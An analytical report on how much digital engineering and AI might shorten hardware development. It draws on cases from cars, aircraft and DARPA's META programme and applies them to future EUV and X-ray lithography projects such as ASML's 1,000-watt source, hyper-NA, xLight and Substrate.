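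Some of the speed comes from accepting more risk. In Autocar Professional's *How Chinese car companies are forcing faster development times*, an executive described a fairly big change to one model that Western engineers expected to take 24 months. The Chinese engineers thought they could do it in six by testing different elements in parallel. He attributed their confidence partly to energy and partly to naivety about what would work. Chinese carmakers also leave some fixes until after a car goes on sale, "sometimes at a cost", according to Transport Topics' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark*.

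### Fewer wings, but a longer programme

Boeing tested far fewer wings in wind tunnels for the 787 airliner than for the 767. *Testimony of Michael Garrett* (Garrett, 2006), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee by Boeing's director of airplane performance, gives the counts as 77 for the 767 in 1980 and 11 for the 787 some 25 years later, a reduction of 86%. Boeing (2003) gave a lower count for the 767, "more than 50", which would make the reduction at least 78%. Garrett said that the 11 wings took fewer people and less time to design, and that the wind-tunnel results matched the predictions.

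His chart shows 38, 18 and 11 wings for the airliners in between. The count had therefore fallen to 11 before the 787, and it stayed at 11 for that aircraft even though Boeing nearly doubled its computing capacity every year while developing it. Garrett explained that engineers still needed the wind tunnel for some flight conditions they couldn't simulate well. He thought it would probably take decades before they could calculate an aircraft's noise well enough to skip the physical tests.

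The whole programme took longer for the Boeing 787 than for the 767. Boeing launched the 767 in July 1978, and it carried its first passengers 50 months later, in September 1982. The 787 took 90 months, from April 2004 to October 2011, and entered service more than three years late. Fasteners ran short, suppliers delivered unfinished sections, and a 2009 test of the airframe revealed a weakness where the wings join the body.

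The 787 was a more ambitious aircraft, so this is not a fair comparison of design methods. Boeing built much of it from carbon-fibre composite and gave suppliers far more of the work. But the delays had little to do with the shape of the wing, so designing that shape faster could not have prevented them. Garrett also showed a target of cutting part of the design process from 18 months to six or less. Meeting that target on the 787 would have saved 12 to 18 of the 90 months.

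### The T-7A trainer

Digital engineering goes further than simulating individual parts by having everyone on a project work from the same detailed computer models, so the people who plan production and maintenance can see the design while it is still easy to change. The best-known example is the T-7A, a jet trainer that Boeing developed with the Swedish company Saab for the US Air Force. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Air Force and Space Force seek a radical shift* (2020), the T-7A convinced Will Roper, then the Air Force's top acquisition official, that the military had to change how it designs new weapons, aircraft and satellites.

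The early results were impressive. Boeing and Saab went from the start of design to first flight in less than three years, according to the National Academies' *Digital Transformation in the Department of the Air Force* (2025). Joining the front of the fuselage to the back for the first time took 30 minutes instead of the usual several days. The finished aircraft differed from its designed shape by at most 0.007 inches, compared with 0.25 inches for earlier prototypes.

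That first flight took place in December 2016. The Air Force awarded the development contract in September 2018 and at first expected to have the aircraft in service in 2024. The War Zone's *T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls* reports that the date slipped by three years. The current plan is to have the first 14 aircraft ready for pilot training in autumn 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026). Testing will continue after that. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* that most development tests should finish by April 2028 and the rest by May 2029.

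Some of the delay came from physics that the models simulated poorly. The aircraft flew as predicted except at the steepest angles to the oncoming air, where it was unstable. The ejection seat also performed poorly in tests, particularly with dummies the size of the smallest pilots. The National Academies think better use of the digital tools might have revealed both problems earlier, but add that models are still immature for flight near an aircraft's limits.

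Other causes had little to do with the quality of the design models. GAO lists extra engineering analysis, late software, and too few aircraft available for testing because of spare parts shortages and problems with maintenance staff. Boeing's agreements with its suppliers also left out data on parts whose failure could kill someone. As a result, the Air Force expects to fly the first 82 aircraft with a safety risk it rates as "serious". A government source told Breaking Defense that Boeing knew too little about what its suppliers had built, so it took "an enormous amount of time" to decide what to do about each new problem. The aircraft can't yet fly in the rain because its access panels don't seal properly.

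The T-7A will have taken about 14 years from the start of design to first use in training, although it first flew after only three. If older methods would have needed six years to reach that flight (an invented figure), digital engineering halved the first stage but shortened the whole project by only 18%, from 17 years to 14. The 14 years include nearly two that the Air Force spent choosing between competing aircraft.

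Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a similar estimate in May 2023. He had tried to get good data on what digital engineering saves, and his "best feel" was about 20% in both time and cost, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He called the method "over-hyped". In his view, engineers can trust the models when a system is a small improvement on an earlier one, but a radically new system needs at least as much real testing as before. He also warned that engineers who save time tend to use it for more design iterations, because they are never completely happy with a design. If he is right, faster analysis will sometimes lead to a better machine without shortening its development.

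### DARPA's attempt at a fivefold cut

The Adaptive Vehicle Make programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to develop complex military systems at least five times as fast (DARPA, 2014). *The META Toolchain* (Sztipanovits, Bapty and colleagues, 2015) explains that the target came from comparing development times in defence with those in the car and chip industries. That comparison is a weak basis for a forecast, since a typical new car differs much less from the one before it than a typical new weapon does.

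DARPA wanted to design vehicles the way engineers design chips, by combining standard parts whose behaviour they already know. Its contractors built a library of more than 1,000 component models. A model of an engine or gearbox, for example, described how the part moves, heats up and connects to other parts. Software combined the components into complete designs and threw out combinations that broke simple rules. It then simulated the remaining designs in increasing detail and checked whether a factory could make them.

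The first public contest, in 2013, was to design the drivetrain of an amphibious infantry vehicle. In three months, more than 1,000 people in over 200 teams submitted 51,424 candidate models, each of which received scores against the vehicle's requirements. DARPA used the tools to design and build a test rig for the drivetrain and chassis. It reported that early tests showed the tools could produce viable designs and build them quickly and correctly.

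In February 2014 DARPA cancelled the two remaining open contests and began handing the software to a new manufacturing institute, years earlier than planned. DARPA said the decision showed its confidence in the tools, and that open contests were a poor fit for military design because it requires specific qualifications and sensitive data. *Systems Engineering and the META Program*, a forum post, says the programme seems to have ended without producing a vehicle, and infers that it lost its funding. Either way, nobody found out whether the method could deliver a complete vehicle five times as fast.

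The best figure for part of the process comes from *Feasibility of a 5x Speedup in System Development due to META Design* (de Weck, 2012), which reports a speedup of 3.8 times on a project to design the electric power system of Boeing's 777 airliner. If design took 40% of a development cycle and nothing else changed, that speedup would make the whole cycle about 1.4 times as fast.

The programme also left the hardest modelling unfinished. DARPA's *Adaptive Vehicle Make Overview* rates the software for combining components as ready to hand over, but the component library needed further work, and the tools for analysing heat and fluid flow had not gone through the programme's main test. Sztipanovits and colleagues warn that analysis is meaningless if nobody has checked the component models against real parts. Chip designers can rely on their models because fabs have measured the same kinds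 of transistor many times, but engineers designing a new light source or etching chamber have no library of checked models for the new parts.

### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

Most published results cover a single task, so there is little evidence yet on how AI affects the length of whole hardware programmes. BMW's engineers, for example, trained models on the company's past crash tests to predict the force on a passenger's shin. The predictions were accurate for a range of crash types and available long before BMW could build a prototype to crash, according to WardsAuto's *BMW Using AI to Plan Crash Test Performance on Drawing Board*. This should help engineers avoid some bad designs, but WardsAuto doesn't report that any car reached the market sooner. McKinsey mentions AI mainly for tracking projects and warning of delays, which is part of the item worth one to three months in its table.

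American weapons programmes publish their schedules, so they provide better evidence of how long development takes from start to finish, though this evidence is more about digital engineering than AI. GAO reported in 2026 that major programmes now expect to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, so digital tools have clearly not made the typical programme fast. But GAO blames the long timelines on how the Pentagon structures and funds programmes, and its annual assessment shows that many programmes have hardly adopted the digital methods it recommends.

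One of these is a new helicopter engine that GE Aerospace is developing for the Army without digital engineering. The Army has delayed the start of production by about three years, mainly to allow more time to fit the engine into two existing helicopters. GE and its suppliers have also struggled to develop manufacturing and quality processes at the planned cost, partly because experienced people left and others had to redo work. The T-7A, which used digital engineering, was delayed by about as long and for some of the same reasons. The engine programme also had its funding cut, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of digital engineering. But the comparison does suggest that digital engineering doesn't prevent integration and supplier problems.

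The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which it calls a "pathfinder" for digital engineering, is a better test that is still under way. The programme received two virtual prototypes in July 2025 and expects the first physical prototype to reach the test site in early 2027 and to fly in early 2028. Army leaders want production to begin 18 months earlier than planned, but an earlier risk analysis found that it could begin as much as 18 months late. The aircraft is getting too heavy, and officials told GAO that the earlier delivery date affected their ability to take weight out of the prototype.

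### Where the gains were large

The largest gains came where engineers understood the physics and had many earlier tests to check their models against. Crash tests follow fixed rules, and carmakers have run them for decades. Engineers also know well how a wing behaves at cruising speed and how two fuselage sections fit together. By contrast, the T-7A had trouble at steep angles and with its ejection seat because the models had not captured the complicated behaviour involved.

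Even large gains of this kind shortened the whole programme only modestly. McKinsey's figures for testing imply an 18 to 28% reduction in development time, and Kendall's estimate for military aircraft was about 20%. Both are rough judgements and cover different methods, so the agreement may be partly luck. A 20% reduction makes development 1.25 times as fast.

The new Chinese carmakers did much better, roughly halving total development time. They simulated more than their rivals, but they also brought parts in-house, separated software from hardware and made decisions faster. Their cars still had to pass certification and depended on suppliers, so these requirements don't always keep a programme slow. A company can reduce the delays they cause if it is willing and able to reorganise. But when Boeing reorganised its supply chain for the 787 by handing more of the work to suppliers, the programme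 got longer.

Better simulation still left people to do most of the remaining thinking, some of which AI engineers could do. In March 2026, Boeing and the Air Force noted that the T-7A programme was short of test points, the specific conditions that a pilot flies to collect data. The shortage came from a backlog of analysis that Boeing had too few people to clear. AI might have cleared much of this backlog, finished the software sooner and noticed in 2018 that the supplier agreements left out essential data, so 20% is not necessarily the most that AI could save. It could not have supplied the missing spare parts, which technicians were taking from some aircraft to keep others flying.

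### Is a scanner more like a car or an aircraft?

A new kind of scanner is more like a new aircraft than a new car. Manufacturers of scanners and aircraft build few of them, depend on specialised suppliers and have to make many modules work together in one machine. Customers then run their own tests before relying on the product. Development can also be delayed by waiting for somebody else's equipment. A new tool may have to wait for time in a busy fab, and a new American cruise missile is running four months late largely because the old aircraft that carry it on test flights were often not fit to fly. Etchers are cheaper and simpler than scanners, and their makers build more of them, so they are probably somewhat closer to cars.

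The comparison with aircraft is too pessimistic in two ways. First, an immature scanner does not put a pilot's life at risk, so a chipmaker can accept one for research and let the toolmaker improve it on site, as happened with ASML's first EUV prototypes. Second, scanners produce data much faster. By mid-2026, the T-7A had flown just over 344 test hours in the nearly eight years since the contract. A scanner running continuously reaches that total in about two weeks, and every wafer it exposes provides measurements that engineers, or an AI, can learn from.

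In other ways toolmaking is harder. The T-7A's 0.007 inches is about 0.18 millimetres, while Intel's acceptance tests for its newest scanner included an overlay of 0.7 nanometres, about 250,000 times smaller. At that scale, the slight warming of a mirror can ruin a wafer, whereas an aircraft designer can safely leave such small effects out of a model. Engineers also know the equations for air flowing over a wing and can measure most of their inputs, but an etcher's plasma depends on reaction rates and wall conditions that engineers often don't know.

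Toolmakers would also find it hard to copy the Chinese carmakers' reorganisation. BYD can make its own battery packs and motors, but ASML could not easily take over EUV mirror polishing from Zeiss. Reusing modules is more realistic, and ASML already does this in its High-NA machines.

Chipmakers might one day accept simulations in place of some qualification tests, as German regulators now do for some of BMW's crash tests. A toolmaker would have to convince only a few customers and no government, but it would first need a long record of correct predictions, which is much harder to build for tools than for cars. Carmakers repeat similar crash tests on every new model, while ASML has introduced only three generations of EUV optics in 20 years.

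## Which projects would speed up most: upgrades, new generations or new kinds of tool?

Toolmakers have less to test when they reuse old parts. An upgrade keeps most of a machine that chipmakers already trust. A new generation keeps the physical principle but usually needs new optics. A new kind of tool may need a new light source, new resists and a chipmaker willing to try them all at once, so more organisations have to finish their work before chipmakers can use the tool to make chips for sale.

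This limits how much a toolmaker gains from its own AI, because a tool is ready only when its slowest part is. Suppose each new part takes between two and six years, with every length in that range equally likely, and different companies develop the parts in parallel. With *m* new parts, the average wait for the last one is

$$T = 2 + 4 \times \frac{m}{m+1} \text{ years}$$

The average wait is 4 years for a project with one part and 5.3 years for a project with five. If AI lets the toolmaker always finish its own part in two years, a project with only that part gets two years shorter on average. A project that also needs parts from four suppliers that don't use AI gets less than two months shorter. If all five companies work twice as fast, the average wait for the five-part project falls to 2.7 years.

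### ASML's 1,000-watt source

ASML expects the more powerful light source it demonstrated in 2025 to let an EUV scanner process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030, up from 220. Michael Purvis, who leads the technical work on the source, said it ran "under all the same requirements that you could see at a customer", according to CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026). ASML raised the power mainly by firing at 100,000 tin droplets a second instead of 60,000, and also by shaping each droplet with two weak laser pulses instead of one.

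A 600-watt source running at 60,000 droplets a second gets 10 millijoules of EUV light from each droplet, and so does a 1,000-watt source running at 100,000. The extra power therefore seems to come from exploding more droplets each second. This leaves less time to clear the debris, because a droplet arrives every 10 millionths of a second instead of every 17.

An ASML spokesperson told Heise that the tests were a research milestone, not a commercial one. The rest of the scanner still has to withstand the higher power permanently and move its reticles faster. With 1.67 times as much light, each part of the wafer gets its dose in 60% of the time, so the reticle has to cross the beam 1.67 times as fast. The stage carrying the reticle also stops and reverses between exposures. Doing that from the higher speed in 60% of the time would require 2.8 times the acceleration, which would make vibration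 harder to control. ASML has some slack because it is aiming for only 1.5 times as many wafers.

At 100,000 pulses a second instead of 50,000, the collector mirror also has to survive twice as many pulses to last as long, although engineers get wear data twice as fast. Pellicles, which have lagged behind the source before, could be another problem.

Some of the remaining work is software, such as timing three laser pulses per droplet and keeping the dose steady. Software can also correct for how a reticle expands as it warms. ASML wants AI to predict those corrections better and faster, using data from the more than 100,000 sensors and actuators in its lithography systems. Engineers can test a new correction within hours on a working machine, but the faster stages, better cooling and stronger lasers have to be built first and then run for months.

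ASML has not confirmed that it can fit the new source to scanners already in fabs. In the best case, according to Heise, ASML could swap the necessary modules. TrendForce suggests the upgrade will focus on the NXE:3800E and High-NA machines, because older scanners have trouble with the heat. Standard and High-NA scanners use largely identical sources, mounted at different angles, which means much of the work would serve both.

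ASML has allowed about five years between the demonstration and the 330-wafer machine. It took at most four years to get from a 500-watt prototype in 2022 to a 600-watt industrial source. AI could probably shorten the redesign and the software work, but the source and scanner would still have to run together for long periods.

### Hyper-NA

Hyper-NA would raise the numerical aperture from 0.55 to at least 0.75. With everything else equal, this reduces the smallest feature from 8 nanometres to about 5.9. It also makes the image harder to keep in focus. The range of heights over which the image stays sharp is roughly

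$$DOF = k_2\frac{\lambda}{NA^2}$$

where *k*₂ again covers the rest of the process. This range would shrink by almost half, so chipmakers would need flatter wafers and probably thinner resist, which gives less protection during etching. ASML can't solve these problems alone.

ASML hasn't promised a delivery date. In 2025 Jos Benschop thought a machine could arrive within five to ten years if there was demand, but the company cautioned that it might never make one, according to The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. At a conference in 2026, Benschop said the industry would probably need the next step by the second half of the 2030s, Malik reports in *The Future Of EUV*. That forecast is about when chipmakers will want finer patterns, not how long the engineering will take, so if AI halved the engineering time, ASML might just start later.

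The optics for hyper-NA may be easier than they were for High-NA. The move to High-NA doubled the size of the mirrors and made them ten times heavier. According to Malik, hyper-NA won't need drastically larger optics, though The Economist had earlier expected another increase in bulk. If Malik is right, ASML could reuse the High-NA platform. Zeiss would still have to learn to make and measure the new mirrors, as it did for High-NA. ASML would then have to build a complete machine, and chipmakers would have to qualify it and prepare resists and reticles.

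The machine also has to be worth buying. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) reports that ASML openly admits hyper-NA may not be economically viable.

### Accelerators as light sources

The American startup xLight wants to replace the tin source with a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them past magnets that alternate in direction. The electrons swerve from side to side and emit light whose wavelength engineers can tune. xLight would put the accelerator outside the fab and pipe its light to as many as 20 scanners. This would remove the droplets, the debris and the collector mirror from each machine.

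The US government has signed a final award of $150 million for xLight to build a prototype in Albany, New York, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *xLight EUV bet* that the company was also in talks to raise $350 million from investors. In *Building the world's most powerful lasers*, xLight says the prototype will be connected to an ASML scanner and running wafers by 2028. The company roadmap that Kelez presented in *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL* also shows work on three production systems by 2030. As of October 2025, xLight had not yet exposed a wafer.

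After the first wafer, xLight would have to show that the source is dependable enough for a whole fab. A failed tin source stops one scanner, but a failed shared source would stop 20, losing 4,400 wafer exposures an hour if each scanner handles 220. With a second accelerator, the scanners would be without light only 0.25% of the time, assuming each accelerator were available 95% of the time, failed independently and could supply all 20 scanners. xLight plans to build in redundancy, but each accelerator is a large installation, so the company can't easily shorten reliability testing by running ten at once. A single system would have to run for about 16 months without failing to show a mean time between failures of 5,000 hours with 90% confidence.

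More light also doesn't make the rest of the scanner faster. Patel and colleagues expect xLight's source to be mostly an evolutionary improvement, because stage speed and mirror heating would soon limit the scanner. ASML has to deal with both problems for its own 1,000-watt source, so xLight could benefit from that work but would also have to compete with ASML's source.

A Chinese project associated with Tsinghua University uses another kind of accelerator source, called steady-state microbunching. Electrons circulate in a ring in bunches so short that they emit light in step, which makes the light much brighter. The project has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. AI Futures Project gives no date for a working source and calls the gap between producing EUV light and building a commercial system "enormous".

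The gap is wider for Tsinghua than for xLight. Export controls keep ASML's EUV scanners out of China, so Tsinghua has no proven scanner to connect its source to. Chinese companies would need their own mirrors, stages and reticles, and they have barely begun research on EUV resists. Even if AI designed an excellent accelerator, most of this work would remain.

### Substrate's X-ray lithography

Substrate, a startup in San Francisco, is building an entirely new lithography tool and intends to use it in its own fabs. The tool prints with X-rays from an accelerator, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. Substrate has published few details, but Patel and colleagues report that it has printed 12-nanometre features and exposed wafers with the help of US national laboratories. They consider the results impressive for about two years of work and say outside contacts have vouched for the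 tool. Their firm had worked with Substrate since 2022, though they say the analysts on their report had no access to confidential information.

Making chips takes more than printing a fine pattern once, because each layer must line up with those below it. Substrate gives its overlay, the error in that alignment, as 1.6 nanometres or better, while Patel and colleagues think 1.0 to 1.2 would be ideal for features this small. X-rays can also pass through the resist and damage transistors underneath.

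Another difficulty comes from the light itself. A given dose *D* delivers fewer photons when the wavelength is shorter, because each photon carries more energy. The number that lands on an area *A* is

$$N = \frac{D\,A\,\lambda}{hc}$$

where *h* is Planck's constant and *c* is the speed of light. This number varies randomly by about √*N*. At a wavelength of 6.5 nanometres, a photon carries about twice the energy of an EUV photon, so the same dose contains half as many and the relative variation is 1.4 times as large. Too few photons in one spot can leave a contact unprinted. A brighter source can supply a higher dose, but the faster electrons that X-rays knock loose in the resist also blur the pattern, and more light doesn't remove that blur.

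Some physical problems are unrelated to X-rays. In early 2024 Substrate fixed a vibration problem by adjusting the air conditioning, according to IO+'s *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC*. A simulation of the tool alone would not have shown the problem.

TrendForce (2025) reports that Substrate aims to begin large-scale chip production by 2028. Patel and colleagues' "absolute best-case scenario" is about a year slower. Counting from October 2025, it allows two more years to develop the process, one for customers to design chips and one to raise production. They call even this "ludicrous speed" by the industry's standards. Hutcheson (2025) is more skeptical in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, writing that the industry's plans next have room for a new tool in 2030, and that early production machines would already have to be shipping to meet that date. Substrate could avoid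 the deadline by running its own fab, but it would then have to develop or buy all the other steps in chipmaking. Hutcheson points out that it has so far developed part of one step among thousands.

### Would a simpler route save more time?

An optimist could argue that AI would save the most time by finding a way around EUV's difficulties. A method that didn't need tin would have spared engineers the years they spent getting enough light out of it. Immersion lithography is a good precedent. It used a layer of water to improve resolution within about six years, while the industry was still struggling with EUV. An AI that knows physics, chemistry and manufacturing might find more ideas like it.

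But many simple ideas already exist, and they have tended to avoid some problems only to run into others. Canon's nanoimprint tool presses a pattern into liquid resin like a stamp, with no EUV source or mirrors. Canon estimates that it costs about 40% less than a comparable ASML machine. The Economist reports that a speck of dirt on the stamp can repeat the same defect across whole wafers, and that keeping the layers aligned in production is difficult. The tool processes 110 wafers an hour, against more than 180 for a High-NA scanner. It has had more success with smartphone displays than with chips. Researchers at MIT made working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM made chips with it in the 1990s, but older methods kept improving, so chipmakers didn't need it.

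A new principle does not always restart work on masks, resists, reliability and qualification, although skeptics argue that it does. At 13.5 nanometres, xLight could use today's scanners, reticles and resists, so the learning would restart mainly for the source and its connection to the fab. xLight also hopes to move to 4.5 nanometres later. Today's EUV mirrors reflect only a narrow band around 13.5 nanometres, so that step would require new mirrors and probably new resists and reticles. Even Substrate can buy etchers and deposition tools that already work, though it has to qualify a complete process around its own exposures.

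How much has to change at once is a better guide than novelty to which projects would speed up most, as immersion lithography showed. No toolmaker publishes how many build-test rounds it expects to need, so the table lists the main remaining tests instead.

| Project | What has to change | Main tests still ahead | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-watt source | Droplet rate, laser pulses, stages, cooling | Long runs of source and scanner together | Laser and mirror suppliers, perhaps pellicle makers |
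| Hyper-NA | Mirrors, and probably resists | Making and measuring mirrors, first machine, qualification | Zeiss, resist and reticle makers, chipmakers |
| xLight at 13.5 nm | Source, beam pipes, fab buildings | First light, first wafer, long runs for 20 scanners | ASML, fab builders, chipmakers |
| Tsinghua source | Source and an entire Chinese scanner | Almost all of them | Chinese makers of optics, stages and resists; chipmakers |
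| Substrate | Source, exposure tool and chip process | Overlay, X-ray damage, yield, chip reliability | Resist and equipment suppliers, chip designers |

Upgrades would probably see the largest percentage cut in development time, because one toolmaker controls much of the work, has records from hundreds of running machines, and can try many changes in software. New kinds of tool could save more years, especially in the early search for a design that works. But later setbacks could more easily erase those savings, because an AI can't learn from the failures of a machine that nobody has run. Hyper-NA would probably gain least in calendar time, since its date depends so much on when chipmakers want it.

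### What two years would be worth

Having the 1,000-watt source in 2028 instead of 2030 would be especially useful because ASML now expects its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Suppose, with invented figures, that fabs have 500 EUV scanners at the start of 2028 and receive 80 more each year, all able to process 220 wafers an hour. Over two years, these scanners would do 1,160 machine-years of work.

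If only the newly delivered scanners had the better source, total EUV output over the two years would rise by about 7%. If ASML could also upgrade 200 of the existing machines at the start, the gain would be 24%. Upgrading all of them would raise it to 50%. So whether the source fits old scanners matters as much as when it is ready. Patel and colleagues estimate that one $225 million EUV scanner can produce more than $650 million worth of finished wafers in a year. If the rest of the fab kept up, a 50% faster machine could add another $650 million over two years, before subtracting the cost of the other steps.

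xLight would add little to this if its source arrived before scanners could use the extra light. If ASML had already made the stages faster and the cooling better, xLight could help mainly by going beyond 1,000 watts. Its slides show a later generation at 3,000 watts, but using that much light to print more wafers would require further changes to the scanner.

Hyper-NA would add nothing this decade even if it came two years sooner. Once it arrived, it could reduce the number of exposures a chip needs. If a future chip had 25 High-NA layers and five of them needed two exposures each, hyper-NA could cut the total from 30 exposures to 25. The same number of exposures would then make 20% more wafers, though a slower or more expensive machine could cancel the gain.

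Finishing the Tsinghua light source two years sooner would matter only if the source were what held back China's EUV scanner. The mirrors or resists could easily take longer. If everything else were ready, those two years would be worth a great deal to China, which would otherwise have no EUV output.

Substrate has the widest range of outcomes. If it opened a fab making 50,000 wafers a month two years early, and ran it at full volume from the first day, it would add 1.2 million wafers. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the average gain would be 120,000. The smallest version of ASML's upgrade, a 7% increase at ten existing fabs of the same size, would add 840,000 over the same two years, so Substrate would need a 70% chance of success to match it. But Substrate's longer-term effect could be much larger. Patel and colleagues put the cost of its tool at roughly $40 million, a tenth of the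 price of a High-NA scanner, and Substrate would not have to wait for mirrors from ASML's production line.
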